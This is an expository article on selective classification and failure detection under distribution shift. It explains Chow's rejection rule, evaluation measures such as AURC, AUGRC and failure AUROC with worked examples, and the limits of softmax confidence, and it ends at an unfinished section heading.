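# Failure detection and classification with rejection under distribution shift

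## What it means for a classifier to reject an input

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. For example, it might label a photograph "ape" or "bear", or a tissue scan "tumour" or "healthy". An ordinary classifier returns a class for every input, even when the evidence is weak. A classifier with a reject option can instead reject an input, which means returning no class, and the input then usually goes to a person. This is meant to prevent silent failures, which are wrong answers that reach the user with no sign that they might be wrong. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, Peng and Sun, 2024) gives a medical example, in which the system refers the patients it would probably misdiagnose to human doctors and diagnoses the rest.

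Research on classifiers that can reject inputs is mainly called selective classification or failure detection. In selective classification, researchers judge a classifier by the errors among the predictions it accepts. In failure detection, they try to separate a classifier's wrong predictions from its right ones, whatever caused the errors. Both become harder under distribution shift, when the inputs a classifier receives in use differ from its training data.

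### The parts of the system

Most of the classifiers in this literature are neural networks for images. Such a network passes the image through a stack of layers. The last of these before the class scores produces the features, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers that summarises the image. A final step converts the features into logits, one raw score per class, and a logit can take any value. The softmax function then converts the logits into positive numbers that sum to 1:

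softmax probability of class k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)]

Here z_k is the logit of class k and K is the number of classes. If the logits for "ape" and "bear" are 2 and 0, the softmax probabilities are about 0.88 and 0.12, and the prediction is "ape". Logits of 12 and 10 give the same probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

The reject option adds a confidence score and a threshold to the classifier. The score is a single number for each input, higher for predictions that deserve more trust. The simplest choice is the largest softmax probability, 0.88 in the example, but a score can also come from the logits, the features or a separately trained model. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) allow any function whose output is meant to separate a classifier's failures from its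 correct predictions. The system outputs the predicted class if the score reaches the threshold and otherwise rejects the input (some papers say "abstains").

Two quantities describe the result at a given threshold:

coverage = accepted inputs / all inputs

selective risk = wrong accepted predictions / accepted inputs

Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 images and gets 100 of them wrong. A threshold that accepts 800 images, 24 of them with wrong labels, gives a coverage of 80% and a selective risk, the error rate among accepted images, of 3%, down from 10% without rejection. But the 200 rejected images include 124 that the classifier labeled correctly, which someone now has to review unnecessarily. Raising the threshold never increases coverage, and it lowers selective risk only to the extent that wrong predictions have lower scores than correct ones.

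Under distribution shift, the formulas stay the same but are applied to the inputs the system receives in use. A classifier with a selective risk of 3% on held-out training data may therefore have a different selective risk in a new hospital.

### Chow's rule

The theory of when to reject an input predates deep learning. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, studied machines that read printed characters, where worn print and electrical noise corrupt the signal. He weighted the consequences of each decision and looked for the system with the lowest expected loss. His alternative criterion was to minimise the error rate for a given rejection rate. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes an optimum rejection rule and derives a general relation between the probabilities of error and rejection.

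In the form now standard, a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1 and a rejection costs c. Write p(k|x) for the true probability that input x belongs to class k. The derivation takes two lines:

1. Answering "k" has expected cost 1 − p(k|x), so the cheapest answer is the most probable class, at an expected cost of 1 − max p(k|x).
2. Rejecting costs c, so rejection is cheaper when 1 − max p(k|x) > c, that is, when max p(k|x) < 1 − c.

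If c = 0.2, a wrong answer incurs five times the loss of a rejection, and Chow's rule rejects whenever the highest class probability is below 0.8. Suppose that probability is 0.9 for 100 images and 0.7 for another 100. Answering all 200 gives an expected loss of 10 + 30 = 40, and rejecting all of them also gives a loss of 40. Chow's rule answers the first 100 and rejects the others, for an expected loss of 10 + 20 = 30. With only two classes, the rule never rejects if c is 0.5 or more, because the higher of the two probabilities is always at least 0.5.

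Users do not always have a cost in mind. A hospital may prefer to fix a minimum coverage and minimize selective risk, or to fix a maximum risk and maximize coverage. Liang and colleagues note that the optimal solutions to these versions of the problem also depend on the true class probabilities.

Chow's rule requires the true class probabilities p(k|x) for the inputs a classifier encounters, but a trained network provides only an estimate learned from training data. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) states that these probabilities cannot be known exactly in practice, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) adds that estimating them is especially difficult with deep networks. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) shows that, for any cost, thresholding a suitable ratio of probability densities reproduces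 Chow's rule, but the optimal version of this method still depends on the true class probabilities.

A bad probability estimate can make a classifier accept an input it should reject. *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024), a paper on networks that give high scores to wrong predictions, gives the example of a picture that mixes a horse with a human body. A person might reasonably give each class about 50%, but the network in the example outputs "horse" at 95%. Answering has an expected cost of 0.5, so with c = 0.2 the right decision is to reject. A threshold of 0.8 on the softmax output would accept the prediction instead.

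*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that errors of this sort make Chow's rule suboptimal even without distribution shift. It proposes a separate reject threshold for each class and reports advantages for this approach in classifying remote-sensing images.

A classifier can decide whether to reject an input without knowing the exact probability of each class. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that at a rejection cost of c = 0.2, knowing that a class's probability exceeds 0.8 is enough to accept the input, so it makes no difference whether the probability is above 0.88 or above 0.96. For the same reason, a score that is too high everywhere can still work if it ranks inputs in the order of their true probabilities, because some higher threshold will reject exactly the inputs that Chow's rule would reject.

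For rejection, ranking correct predictions above errors matters more than calibration, the agreement between confidence and how often predictions are correct. A classifier with 90% accuracy that assigned a confidence of 0.9 to every prediction would be perfectly calibrated but useless for rejection, since no threshold could separate its errors from its correct answers. *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* cites earlier experiments in which models trained with calibration methods performed poorly at failure detection. Calibration still matters if the threshold is set at 1 − c and not tuned.

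### How inputs shift

Under covariate shift, inputs look different or occur with different frequency, but the correct label for a given input stays the same. Jaeger and colleagues count image corruptions, such as blur and noise, as covariate shift, along with new recording conditions, such as scans from a different hospital or satellite images from another season. They also include unseen sub-classes, which are new varieties of a familiar class, such as a breed of animal absent from the training set.

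Semantic shift, or new-class shift, occurs when a classifier receives inputs whose true class is not one it can predict. Researchers divide these out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs by how far they are from the training data. Near-OOD inputs belong to unseen classes that resemble the training classes and appear in familiar settings. Far-OOD inputs are plainly different, such as images from an unrelated data set.

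Papers use the same terms for different things. Liang and colleagues call new classes "label shift", which elsewhere in machine learning usually means a change in how often the known classes occur. Jaeger and colleagues use "subpopulation shift" for unseen varieties of a class and warn that other work uses it for changed frequencies.

Covariate shift leaves the true probabilities p(k|x) unchanged, so Chow's rule still gives the same ideal decision for any particular image. The network estimates those probabilities less accurately, though, because its training data included few or no such images. Semantic shift violates the assumption that every image belongs to a known class. A meerkat has zero probability of being an ape or a bear, so either answer is wrong, and rejection has the lower expected loss at every c below 1. But softmax probabilities always sum to 1 over the known classes. With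 two classes, the larger probability is at least 0.5 even for a meerkat, and ordinary training on apes and bears does nothing to keep it from being 0.99.

### One classifier, several kinds of image

Jaeger and colleagues use a hypothetical classifier that distinguishes "ape" from "bear" to explain the problem. Suppose the apes in its training images were gorillas and chimpanzees, photographed in good light.

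A sharp photograph of a gorilla is a clean input from the training distribution. The classifier usually classifies it correctly, and the system should then answer. But the classifier can misclassify clean inputs too. A tree may hide half the animal, leaving too little evidence of its class, or the network may have fitted that sort of picture badly. If the classifier predicts "bear" for a gorilla, the system should reject the input.

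A classifier should reject a blurred photograph of a bear if the blur has changed its prediction to "ape". If it still predicts "bear", rejection would discard a correct answer. Similarly, it should reject a photograph of a gibbon, a kind of ape it never saw in training, only if its prediction is wrong. The correct label is "ape", and a classifier that has learned general features of apes may well predict it. Rejecting every gibbon would discard the correct predictions that this generalisation makes possible.

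A picture of a meerkat is near-OOD, since it shows an animal in a similar setting, and a picture of a house number is far-OOD. The classifier can only label them "ape" or "bear", which are both wrong, so the system should always reject them.

### Wrong predictions and foreign inputs

In all these cases, whether to reject the input depends only on whether the prediction is wrong. Jaeger and colleagues call this the failure label, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Much research instead uses an outlier label, which is 1 if the input comes from outside the training distribution and 0 if it comes from inside. Unlike the outlier label, the failure label depends on the classifier's weights, so the same image can be a failure for one network and a success for another.

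| Image | Prediction | Failure label | Outlier label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp gorilla | ape | 0 | 0 |
| Gorilla half hidden by a tree | bear | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly blurred bear | bear | 0 | disputable |
| Heavily blurred bear | ape | 1 | disputable |
| Gibbon | ape | 0 | disputable |
| Gibbon in the shade | bear | 1 | disputable |
| Meerkat | bear | 1 | 1 |
| House number | ape | 1 | 1 |

The outlier label and the failure label agree on the unseen classes and on the easy gorilla. They disagree on the half-hidden gorilla, which is in-distribution but misclassified. A test based on the outlier label rewards a confidence score for accepting that image, even though the predicted class is wrong. For the blurred bears and the gibbons, the outlier label has no settled value, because nobody can say how much blur takes an image out of the training distribution. Jaeger and colleagues call this question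 "highly subjective" for covariate shift. Counting these images as outliers creates the opposite disagreement, because the test then rewards a detector for rejecting correct predictions.

Suppose a classifier receives 1,000 images, 900 of them familiar and 100 of them meerkats, and misclassifies 90 of the familiar ones. A perfect outlier detector rejects only the 100 meerkats, so coverage is 90% and the selective risk is still 10%. A perfect failure detector accepts only the 810 correct predictions. If the meerkats are replaced with 100 blurred apes and bears, of which the classifier gets 70 right, an outlier detector that flags every blurred image discards those 70 correct answers and still accepts the same 90 errors. A perfect failure detector accepts 880 images, all correctly classified. Liang and colleagues conclude from the same kind of reasoning that out-of-distribution detection is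 only a weak form of what users need to get reliable predictions.

The outlier label is appropriate in some settings. Jaeger and colleagues acknowledge that in anomaly detection there may be no classifier whose errors can be counted. A cautious hospital might also want to hold back every image from a new scanner until somebody has checked the machine, and accept the loss of coverage. But most papers on OOD detection start from a trained classifier and give detecting its errors as their purpose, so the failure label seems clearly the better target for them. *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* uses the failure label for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. Under this label, greyscale pictures of an aeroplane or a horse should be accepted if the prediction is right, and all images from unseen classes should be rejected.

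Four lines of research nevertheless pursue this aim, each with its own test. Misclassification detection measures how well a score ranks right predictions above wrong ones, nearly always on inputs from the training distribution. Selective classification, which descends from Chow's work, measures risk against coverage, also mostly without shift. OOD detection uses the outlier label, and its tests consist almost entirely of inputs from unseen classes. Uncertainty estimation aims at "meaningful" confidence values and relies on proper scoring rules, such as the log-likelihood. These rules evaluate probabilistic forecasts, reward good ranking and good calibration together, and cannot handle a score that is not a probability. Jaeger and colleagues attribute the separation to boundaries between fields that became more rigid over time. They found few exceptions, among them an uncertainty study with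 corrupted images and work on selective question answering in unfamiliar domains. The separation also limited comparisons between methods. ConfidNet from misclassification detection, Deep Gamblers from selective classification and a method by DeVries and Taylor from OOD detection all train a network to produce a confidence value of its own, but according to Jaeger and colleagues, nobody had compared the three before their FD-Shifts study in 2022.

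## How a classifier that can reject is measured

Different users want different thresholds (a cancer clinic will want a stricter one than a photo library), and a researcher comparing confidence scores usually does not know who will use the scores. The standard approach is to measure coverage and selective risk at every threshold and summarize the results in one number. Researchers have proposed several such numbers, which sometimes rank the same two systems differently.

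### The risk-coverage curve

Suppose a classifier labels ten photographs and gets two wrong. We rank the predictions by confidence score, with rank 1 the most confident. A threshold just below the highest score accepts one prediction, a slightly lower threshold accepts two, and the lowest accepts all ten. With k predictions accepted, coverage is k/10 and the selective risk R_k is the fraction of the first k that are wrong. Plotting R_k against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve.

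The curve depends only on where the errors fall in the ranking. Here is the selective risk for three possible rankings of the same ten predictions, in percent:

| Coverage | Errors at ranks 1 and 10 | Errors at ranks 5 and 6 | Errors at ranks 9 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 60% | 17 | 33 | 0 |
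| 70% | 14 | 29 | 0 |
| 80% | 13 | 25 | 0 |
| 90% | 11 | 22 | 11 |
| 100% | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Every column ends at 20%, the error rate without rejection. With errors at ranks 1 and 10, rejecting one photograph nearly halves the risk. Rejecting more raises it again, because each further rejection removes a correct prediction while the more confident error remains.

A user who has fixed either the coverage or the maximum risk can read the other off the risk-coverage curve. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classification with controlled risk, reports selective risk at coverages of 50%, 70%, 80% and 90%. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which matches mass spectra to molecules, also sets a maximum risk and reports the coverage that remains.

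If all ten predictions had the same score, no threshold could separate them, and the selective risk should be 20% at every coverage. A program that breaks ties by the order of the data file could instead produce any column of the table, depending on that order. *ShiftGuard* avoids this by using the expected risk over random orderings of the tied predictions.

### AURC and excess AURC

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average of the selective risks:

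AURC = (R_1 + R_2 + … + R_n) / n

A lower area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is better. For ten predictions ranked from most to least confident, AURC is about 0.303 if the errors are at ranks 1 and 10, 0.149 if they are at ranks 5 and 6, and 0.031 if they are at ranks 9 and 10.

The first of these values is so high because of the error at rank 1. An error at rank k belongs to every accepted set of k or more predictions, and it adds 1/j to the selective risk when the system accepts j of them. Its total contribution to AURC is therefore

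(1/n) × [1/k + 1/(k+1) + … + 1/n]

For ten predictions, this is 0.293 for an error at rank 1, 0.085 at rank 5 and 0.010 at rank 10. An error at rank 1 counts about twice as much as errors at ranks 5 and 6 together.

The imbalance grows with the size of the test set. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2024) shows that with unlimited data, AURC is a weighted error rate. The weight of an error is −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of predictions with a score no higher than its own. The average weight over all predictions is 1. An error in the middle of the ranking has a weight of 0.69, and an error at the boundary of the most confident 1% has a weight of 4.6. The weight has no upper limit.

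A score that ranks predictions at random has the same expected selective risk at every coverage, so its expected AURC equals the overall error rate, which is 0.2 here. By AURC, the ranking with errors at positions 1 and 10 is considerably worse than random.

The other reference is the lowest AURC possible at a given accuracy. A perfect score places every correct prediction above every error. For a classifier with accuracy a, the selective risk is then zero up to a coverage of a, and 1 − a/c at any higher coverage c. With an error rate of r = 1 − a, the area under this ideal curve is

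lowest AURC ≈ r + (1 − r) × ln(1 − r)

For r = 0.2 the formula gives 0.021. The exact sum for ten predictions is 0.031, the value for errors at ranks 9 and 10, and the difference disappears on large test sets. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, derive both versions and define the excess AURC:

excess AURC = AURC − lowest AURC at the same accuracy

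It is zero for a perfect ranking, about 0.118 for errors at ranks 5 and 6, and about 0.272 for errors at ranks 1 and 10. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) studies the same quantity at each coverage level, as the gap between the ideal curve and the real one.

Excess AURC depends on accuracy as well as ranking, although many researchers have treated it as a pure measure of ranking because they thought the subtraction removed the effect of accuracy. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, point out that one can easily construct cases where the more accurate model has the better excess AURC although it ranks no better. For example, a random score, which contains no information about which predictions are wrong, has an excess AURC of 0.2 − 0.021 =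 0.179 at an error rate of 20% and 0.8 − 0.478 = 0.322 at an error rate of 80%.

### Failure AUROC

Failure AUROC does isolate the ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen error, with a tie counting as one half:

failure AUROC = (correct–wrong pairs in the right order + ½ × tied pairs) / all correct–wrong pairs

Two errors and eight correct predictions form 16 pairs, and the failure AUROC is the fraction of pairs in which the correct prediction ranks above the error. If the errors are at ranks 1 and 10, the first has no correct predictions above it and the second has all eight, so the failure AUROC is 8/16 = 0.5. If the errors are at ranks 5 and 6, each has four correct predictions above it, which again gives 0.5. If they are at ranks 9 and 10, each has all eight above it, which gives 1.

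The measure does not depend on how common errors are, so it is useful for following one system over time. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, compute it monthly for detectors of malicious Android apps. The trend shows whether the confidence score is getting worse at finding errors, separately from whether the detector is making more of them.

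The same independence is a problem when a method changes the classifier as well as the score. Some methods add a term to the training loss or switch off random parts of the network during training. The retrained network makes different errors, so each method is tested on a different set. Jaeger and colleagues warn that a method that damages the classifier may add errors that are easy to detect, and so get a high failure AUROC.

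The ten photographs show how large the effect can be. With errors at ranks 5 and 6, failure AUROC is 0.5. If retraining keeps the ranking but makes the classifier also get the photographs at ranks 8, 9 and 10 wrong, accuracy falls from 80% to 50%. Failure AUROC nevertheless rises to 0.92, because the three new errors rank below every correct prediction and 23 of the 25 pairs are now in the right order. The retrained classifier is worse, since its selective risk is at least as high at every coverage. AURC rises accordingly, from 0.149 to 0.214, but excess AURC improves from 0.118 to 0.037, because the lowest possible AURC rises by more than AURC does.

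Jaeger and colleagues found a milder case in published work. The original paper on ConfidNet, which trains an extra network to predict confidence, reported a better failure AUROC than a baseline built on Monte Carlo dropout. That baseline runs the classifier many times with random units switched off and averages the softmax outputs. Jaeger and colleagues reproduced the advantage on two sets of small images, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. But dropout also made the classifier more accurate, and the baseline did better on AURC, which reflects both effects. Its AURC on CIFAR-100 was 0.0670, lower than ConfidNet's 0.0727, and it was slightly better on CIFAR-10.

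Reporting accuracy alongside failure AUROC would show such effects, but it would not determine which system is better when one has higher accuracy and the other has higher failure AUROC.

### AUGRC

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, propose a different combination of accuracy and ranking. They replace selective risk with generalized risk, which divides by all inputs instead of the accepted ones:

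generalized risk = wrong accepted predictions / all inputs = coverage × selective risk

The area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC) is the average of the generalized risk over all coverages. Lower is better, and the worst possible value is ½.

With errors at ranks 1 and 10, the generalized risk is 0.1 for the first nine steps and 0.2 for the last, which averages to 0.11. With errors at ranks 5 and 6, it is zero for four steps, 0.1 for one and 0.2 for five, which also averages to 0.11. An error at rank k adds 1/n to the generalized risk at every step from k onwards, so it contributes (n − k + 1)/n² to the average. This contribution falls linearly down the ranking, from 0.10 at rank 1 to 0.01 at rank 10.

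| Errors at ranks | Failure AUROC | AURC | Excess AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 10 | 0.5 | 0.303 | 0.272 | 0.11 |
| 5 and 6 | 0.5 | 0.149 | 0.118 | 0.11 |
| 9 and 10 | 1.0 | 0.031 | 0 | 0.03 |

AUGRC and failure AUROC agree on the first two rankings because one formula connects them. Write acc for accuracy:

1. The system accepts an error at every coverage high enough to reach its rank. The share of coverages at which this happens is the share of predictions ranked below the error.
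2. Some of the predictions below it are other errors. On average half of all errors lie below a given one, which contributes ½(1 − acc).
3. The rest are correct predictions that the error outranks. Their average share is acc × (1 − failure AUROC).
4. Errors make up 1 − acc of all inputs, so multiplying by that share gives the result.

AUGRC = (1 − failure AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + ½(1 − acc)²

At 80% accuracy and a failure AUROC of 0.5, the formula gives 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10. The 0.11 in the table comes from summing the steps of the curve. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (Kuboyama, 2026) instead joins the points with straight lines, which lowers the result by the error rate divided by 2n and matches the formula. The difference is tiny on a test set of 10,000 images, but Kuboyama notes that the choice can change which of two systems scores better.

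The first term of the formula is the amount that ranking errors add to AUGRC, and the second is the AUGRC of a perfect ranking. AUGRC falls when either accuracy or failure AUROC rises and the other is unchanged. At 90% accuracy and a failure AUROC of 0.9, raising accuracy by one percentage point lowers AUGRC about as much as raising failure AUROC by 0.02. The formula fixes this weighting in advance, without considering the needs of a particular hospital, so combining the two measures into a single number doesn't solve the problem of how to weight them.

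When two scores are computed from the same trained network, accuracy is identical, so AUGRC and failure AUROC must rank them in the same order. The two measures can rank scores differently only when the scores come from different classifiers.

Comparing confidence scores also takes more labeled data than comparing accuracies. If two systems make identical predictions, we know their accuracies tie without any labels, but their AUGRCs depend on which of the shared predictions are wrong. Kuboyama measured how many labels from a pool of 10,000 images were needed to pick the best confidence score for pretrained image classifiers. Certifying the best score took 68% to 91% of the labels. With a small tolerance of 0.0005 in AUGRC, it still took 50% to 67%. Needing this many labels is a serious problem in a new hospital, where labels are scarce.

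### The dispute over the headline number

Jaeger and colleagues recommended AURC as the primary measure for all failure detection research. It works for any confidence score and includes the score's effect on the classifier in a single number, so researchers don't have to combine two results by hand. Traub and colleagues, including Jaeger and Lüth, later argued against AURC.

Selective risk is the chance that an accepted prediction is wrong, which is what a patient wants to know once the system has answered. Part of Traub and colleagues' objection is that a developer comparing systems, who has no accepted prediction yet, needs the chance that an incoming case will be both accepted and wrong, and that averaging selective risk over thresholds does not give this. The average puts too much weight on confident errors, because selective risk divides the number of errors by the number of accepted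 predictions, which is small at low coverage.

Worse, AURC can give a better score to a classifier with both lower accuracy and lower failure AUROC. The classifier with errors at ranks 1 and 10 has higher accuracy than one with errors at ranks 4, 5 and 6 (80% against 70%) and a higher failure AUROC (0.5 against 0.43), yet its AURC is worse (0.303 against 0.259). Its AUGRC is better (0.11 against 0.18). Traub and colleagues construct a similar example with twenty predictions.

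Traub and colleagues also found a real case on CIFAR-10 in which the system with better accuracy and better ranking had the worse AURC. That system used a confidence value learned by Deep Gamblers, a method that trains the network with an option to abstain. The other used the spread of the class probabilities under Monte Carlo dropout. The Deep Gamblers system made 446 errors, and a few very confident ones were enough to give it the worse AURC. When Traub and colleagues looked at the images behind each system's most confident errors, they found ambiguous pictures and wrong labels. If that is typical, AURC puts the most weight on the part of the test set where the labels are least reliable.

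To find out how much this matters, they compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets, without distribution shift, and averaged the ranks over 500 random resamplings of each test set. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of the six datasets. Statistical tests suggested that the rankings were stable under each measure, so the changes are unlikely to be due to chance. But counting changes in the top three overstates the disagreement. In their rankings on the original test sets, the method or tied methods in first place are the same under both measures on all six datasets. The changes occur lower in the rankings. On CIFAR-10, for example, the Deep Gamblers confidence value moves from eighth place to third.

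AURC can still be a reasonable choice. Herzog and colleagues considered AUGRC for their malware study but kept excess AURC because they wanted to penalise confident errors, which reach an analyst only when the threshold is so strict that the system rejects nearly everything. Their data show that such errors are a reasonable worry under distribution shift. They tested CADE, which assumes that errors lie far from the training data, but on apps from later years its errors were concentrated among the apps it scored as familiar. They also report that the two measures ranked methods similarly in their study, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

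The choice between AURC and AUGRC depends partly on what the confident errors are. In CIFAR-10 they look largely like labeling mistakes, so a measure that magnifies them magnifies noise. In malware they may be new threats that resemble harmless software, and then they are the errors that matter most. AUGRC seems the better default for comparing methods across many datasets, mainly because its score cannot improve when a system gets worse at everything. AURC also weights a coverage of 1% as heavily as a coverage of 90%, though few people would deploy a classifier that answers one input in a hundred. Someone who intends to accept only a small, confident share of inputs should look directly at the selective risk at that coverage. Traub and colleagues suggest restricting AUGRC to the relevant range of coverages in such cases. It is also easy to report both areas, as *Calibrated selective prediction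 using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) does.

If every error counts as 1, neither area distinguishes a missed tumour from a false alarm. *UtilityBench* (2026), which evaluates language models whose errors differ in severity, proves that two systems can have the same AURC even when one makes its more serious errors with much higher confidence. The proof covers any measure computed only from the sequence of right and wrong answers, including AUGRC and failure AUROC as defined above. Both areas can weight each error by its severity instead of counting it as 1, but someone has to specify the weights.

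All of these measures also assume a single ranking, which systems that reject on two scores at once do not have. Those systems need separate measures, such as DS-F1 and DS-AURC.

### Test sets with unseen classes

When a test set includes unseen classes, every image from those classes that the classifier accepts counts as an error. The formulas stay the same, but the results now depend on how many such images the researcher included.

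The number of unfamiliar images in a test set can change which of two confidence scores has the higher failure AUROC. Suppose a classifier gets 810 of 900 familiar images right, and the test set also contains meerkats, which are unfamiliar. The errors are the 90 misclassified familiar images plus all the meerkats, and failure AUROC is an average over these two groups, weighted by their size. If score P separates correct predictions from familiar errors with an AUROC of 0.95 and from meerkats with 0.70, and score Q does so with 0.80 and 0.90, then P has the higher failure AUROC with 10 meerkats (0.925 to 0.81), but Q does with 100 (0.853 to 0.818). The ranking by AUGRC also reverses, because both scores belong to the same classifier.

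Jaeger and colleagues remove one source of this confusion. When they report results for unseen classes, they drop misclassified images of familiar classes from the test set, so the result measures only how well a score separates correct predictions from images of unseen classes. It doesn't show how well the score handles the mixture of errors that a deployed system will encounter.

The share of unseen images still affects AURC and AUGRC under this protocol. If that share is u, then accuracy on the remaining set is 1 − u, and the closed form becomes

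AUGRC = (1 − failure AUROC) × u × (1 − u) + ½u²

With a failure AUROC of 0.9, AUGRC is 0.014 when a tenth of the images are unseen (u = 0.1) and 0.15 when half are (u = 0.5). In the second case, 0.125 of the 0.15 comes from the ½u² term, which no confidence score can reduce.

The share of unseen images in a test set can make an easier problem look harder. For a CIFAR-10 classifier with the ordinary softmax score, Traub and colleagues report an AUGRC of 0.166 when the unseen images come from CIFAR-100 and 0.291 when they are street-view house numbers from SVHN. CIFAR-10 contains animals and vehicles, so house numbers should be easier to tell apart from them. Test set size probably explains most of the gap, since the standard SVHN test set has about 26,000 images and the CIFAR-100 test set has 10,000. If the benchmark used all of them, the lowest possible AUGRC would be roughly 0.27 for SVHN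 and 0.13 for CIFAR-100, and the softmax score would separate the house numbers slightly better. AUGRC and AURC values from different unseen classes are therefore not comparable unless the shares of unseen images match. For the same reason, a user who expects one unseen image in a thousand learns little from a test in which half the images are unseen.

### Calibration and ranking

Unlike these measures, calibration depends on the size of the confidence score. The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions.

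A constant score can be perfectly calibrated and still useless for rejection. If all ten photographs get a confidence of 0.8 and two of the predictions are wrong, the ECE is 0, but failure AUROC is 0.5 and AURC is 0.2, the same as for random rejection.

If the predictions now have scores of 0.999, 0.998 and so on down to 0.990, with the errors at ranks 9 and 10, the ranking is perfect. Failure AUROC is therefore 1, and a threshold between 0.991 and 0.992 rejects exactly the two errors. Calibration is poor, because the average confidence is above 0.99 and the accuracy is 80%, which gives an ECE of about 0.19. A user who treated the scores as probabilities of being correct and set the threshold at 0.8 would accept all ten predictions.

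Any transformation that changes the scores but preserves their order can greatly alter the ECE while leaving the risk-coverage curve unchanged. Most of the common calibration methods nearly preserve the order. Rabanser and Papernot conclude that these methods do little to bring a classifier closer to the ideal curve, since they rarely change the ranking. Improving rejection requires a score that ranks the predictions differently, for instance one that uses the network's features or combines several models.

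## Softmax confidence as a rejection rule, and its limits

The simplest confidence score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP). *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2017) established it as the baseline, and researchers still compare most new scores with it. MSP needs no retraining and almost no extra computation. If the softmax probabilities were the true class probabilities, thresholding MSP would be Chow's rule, and no other score could do better when all errors are equally bad.

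In practice, softmax probabilities are only estimates, and the maximum softmax probability (MSP) can fail as a rejection score. Some failures come from the formula that converts logits into a score, and a different formula fixes them. Others occur because the softmax discards information or the logits never contained it.

### Scores computed from the softmax probabilities

The softmax probability p_k of class k is the exponential of its logit z_k divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. Dividing both by the exponential of the largest logit gives MSP in a form that explains most of its behaviour:

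MSP = 1 / [1 + Σ exp(−g_j)]

The sum runs over every class except the predicted one, and g_j is the gap between the predicted class's logit and the logit of class j. A class that ties with the predicted one adds 1 to the sum. A class whose logit is 2 lower adds 0.14, and one whose logit is 10 lower adds less than 0.0001.

Three other common scores use more of the probabilities:

negative entropy = Σ p_k ln p_k

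DOCTOR score = Σ p_k²

probability margin = largest p_k − second-largest p_k

DOCTOR (Granese et al., 2021) has two versions. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2023) shows that when DOCTOR uses only the network's outputs, one version ranks inputs exactly as the sum of squares does and the other exactly as MSP does. The DOCTOR paper nevertheless reports different results for MSP and the version equivalent to it. Cattelan and Silva suspect numerical imprecision, because the original tests used a limited number of thresholds.

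With two classes, all four scores rank inputs identically. With three or more they can disagree:

| Class probabilities | MSP | Negative entropy | DOCTOR score | Probability margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.60 | −0.67 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.60 | −0.95 | 0.44 | 0.40 |

The first prediction is more confident according to entropy and DOCTOR, but the second is more confident according to the margin. They tie under MSP, which is correct if the probabilities are accurate, because each prediction then has a 40% chance of being wrong.

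The differences between scores are small on some real networks. Cattelan and Silva compare scores by normalised AURC, which is a score's excess AURC divided by that of a random score, so 0 is a perfect ranking and 1 is a random one. They tested VGG16, an older convolutional network, on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. MSP scored 0.184, DOCTOR 0.186, the probability margin 0.190 and entropy 0.197.

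### Why MSP finds ordinary errors

A decision boundary is the set of inputs for which the two highest logits are equal. The top two classes then have the same softmax probability, so the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is at most 0.5. Away from the boundary, the gap between the two logits widens and MSP rises. Errors on familiar kinds of input tend to lie near a boundary, where a small difference in evidence decides the prediction. For example, a photo of a gorilla half hidden by a tree gives the network some evidence for both "ape" and "bear".

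Training also pushes the network's probabilities toward accurate values. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives the true class. The loss is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 4.6 when p is 0.01. On training images where apes and bears look alike, a network that always answered "ape" with 99% probability would incur a large loss on the bears. The average loss is lowest when the probabilities match the actual proportions of apes and bears among those images. Cattelan and Silva give this as the reason simple retuning is unlikely to beat MSP on a network whose developers aimed for a low cross-entropy.

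MSP detects failures well when there is no distribution shift. Jaeger and colleagues report failure AUROCs between 0.87 and 0.94 for small convolutional networks on six image datasets.

The same mechanism should work under mild covariate shift, if blur weakens the features that separate apes from bears and so narrows the gap. Liang and colleagues illustrate both this and its limit with an artificial problem that has four overlapping classes of points in a plane. When they displaced every point by a small random amount, most errors were still close to a boundary. Larger displacements moved many points deep into the region of another class. No score that compares classes can detect an error there, because the wrong class scores well above the others.

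### What the softmax discards

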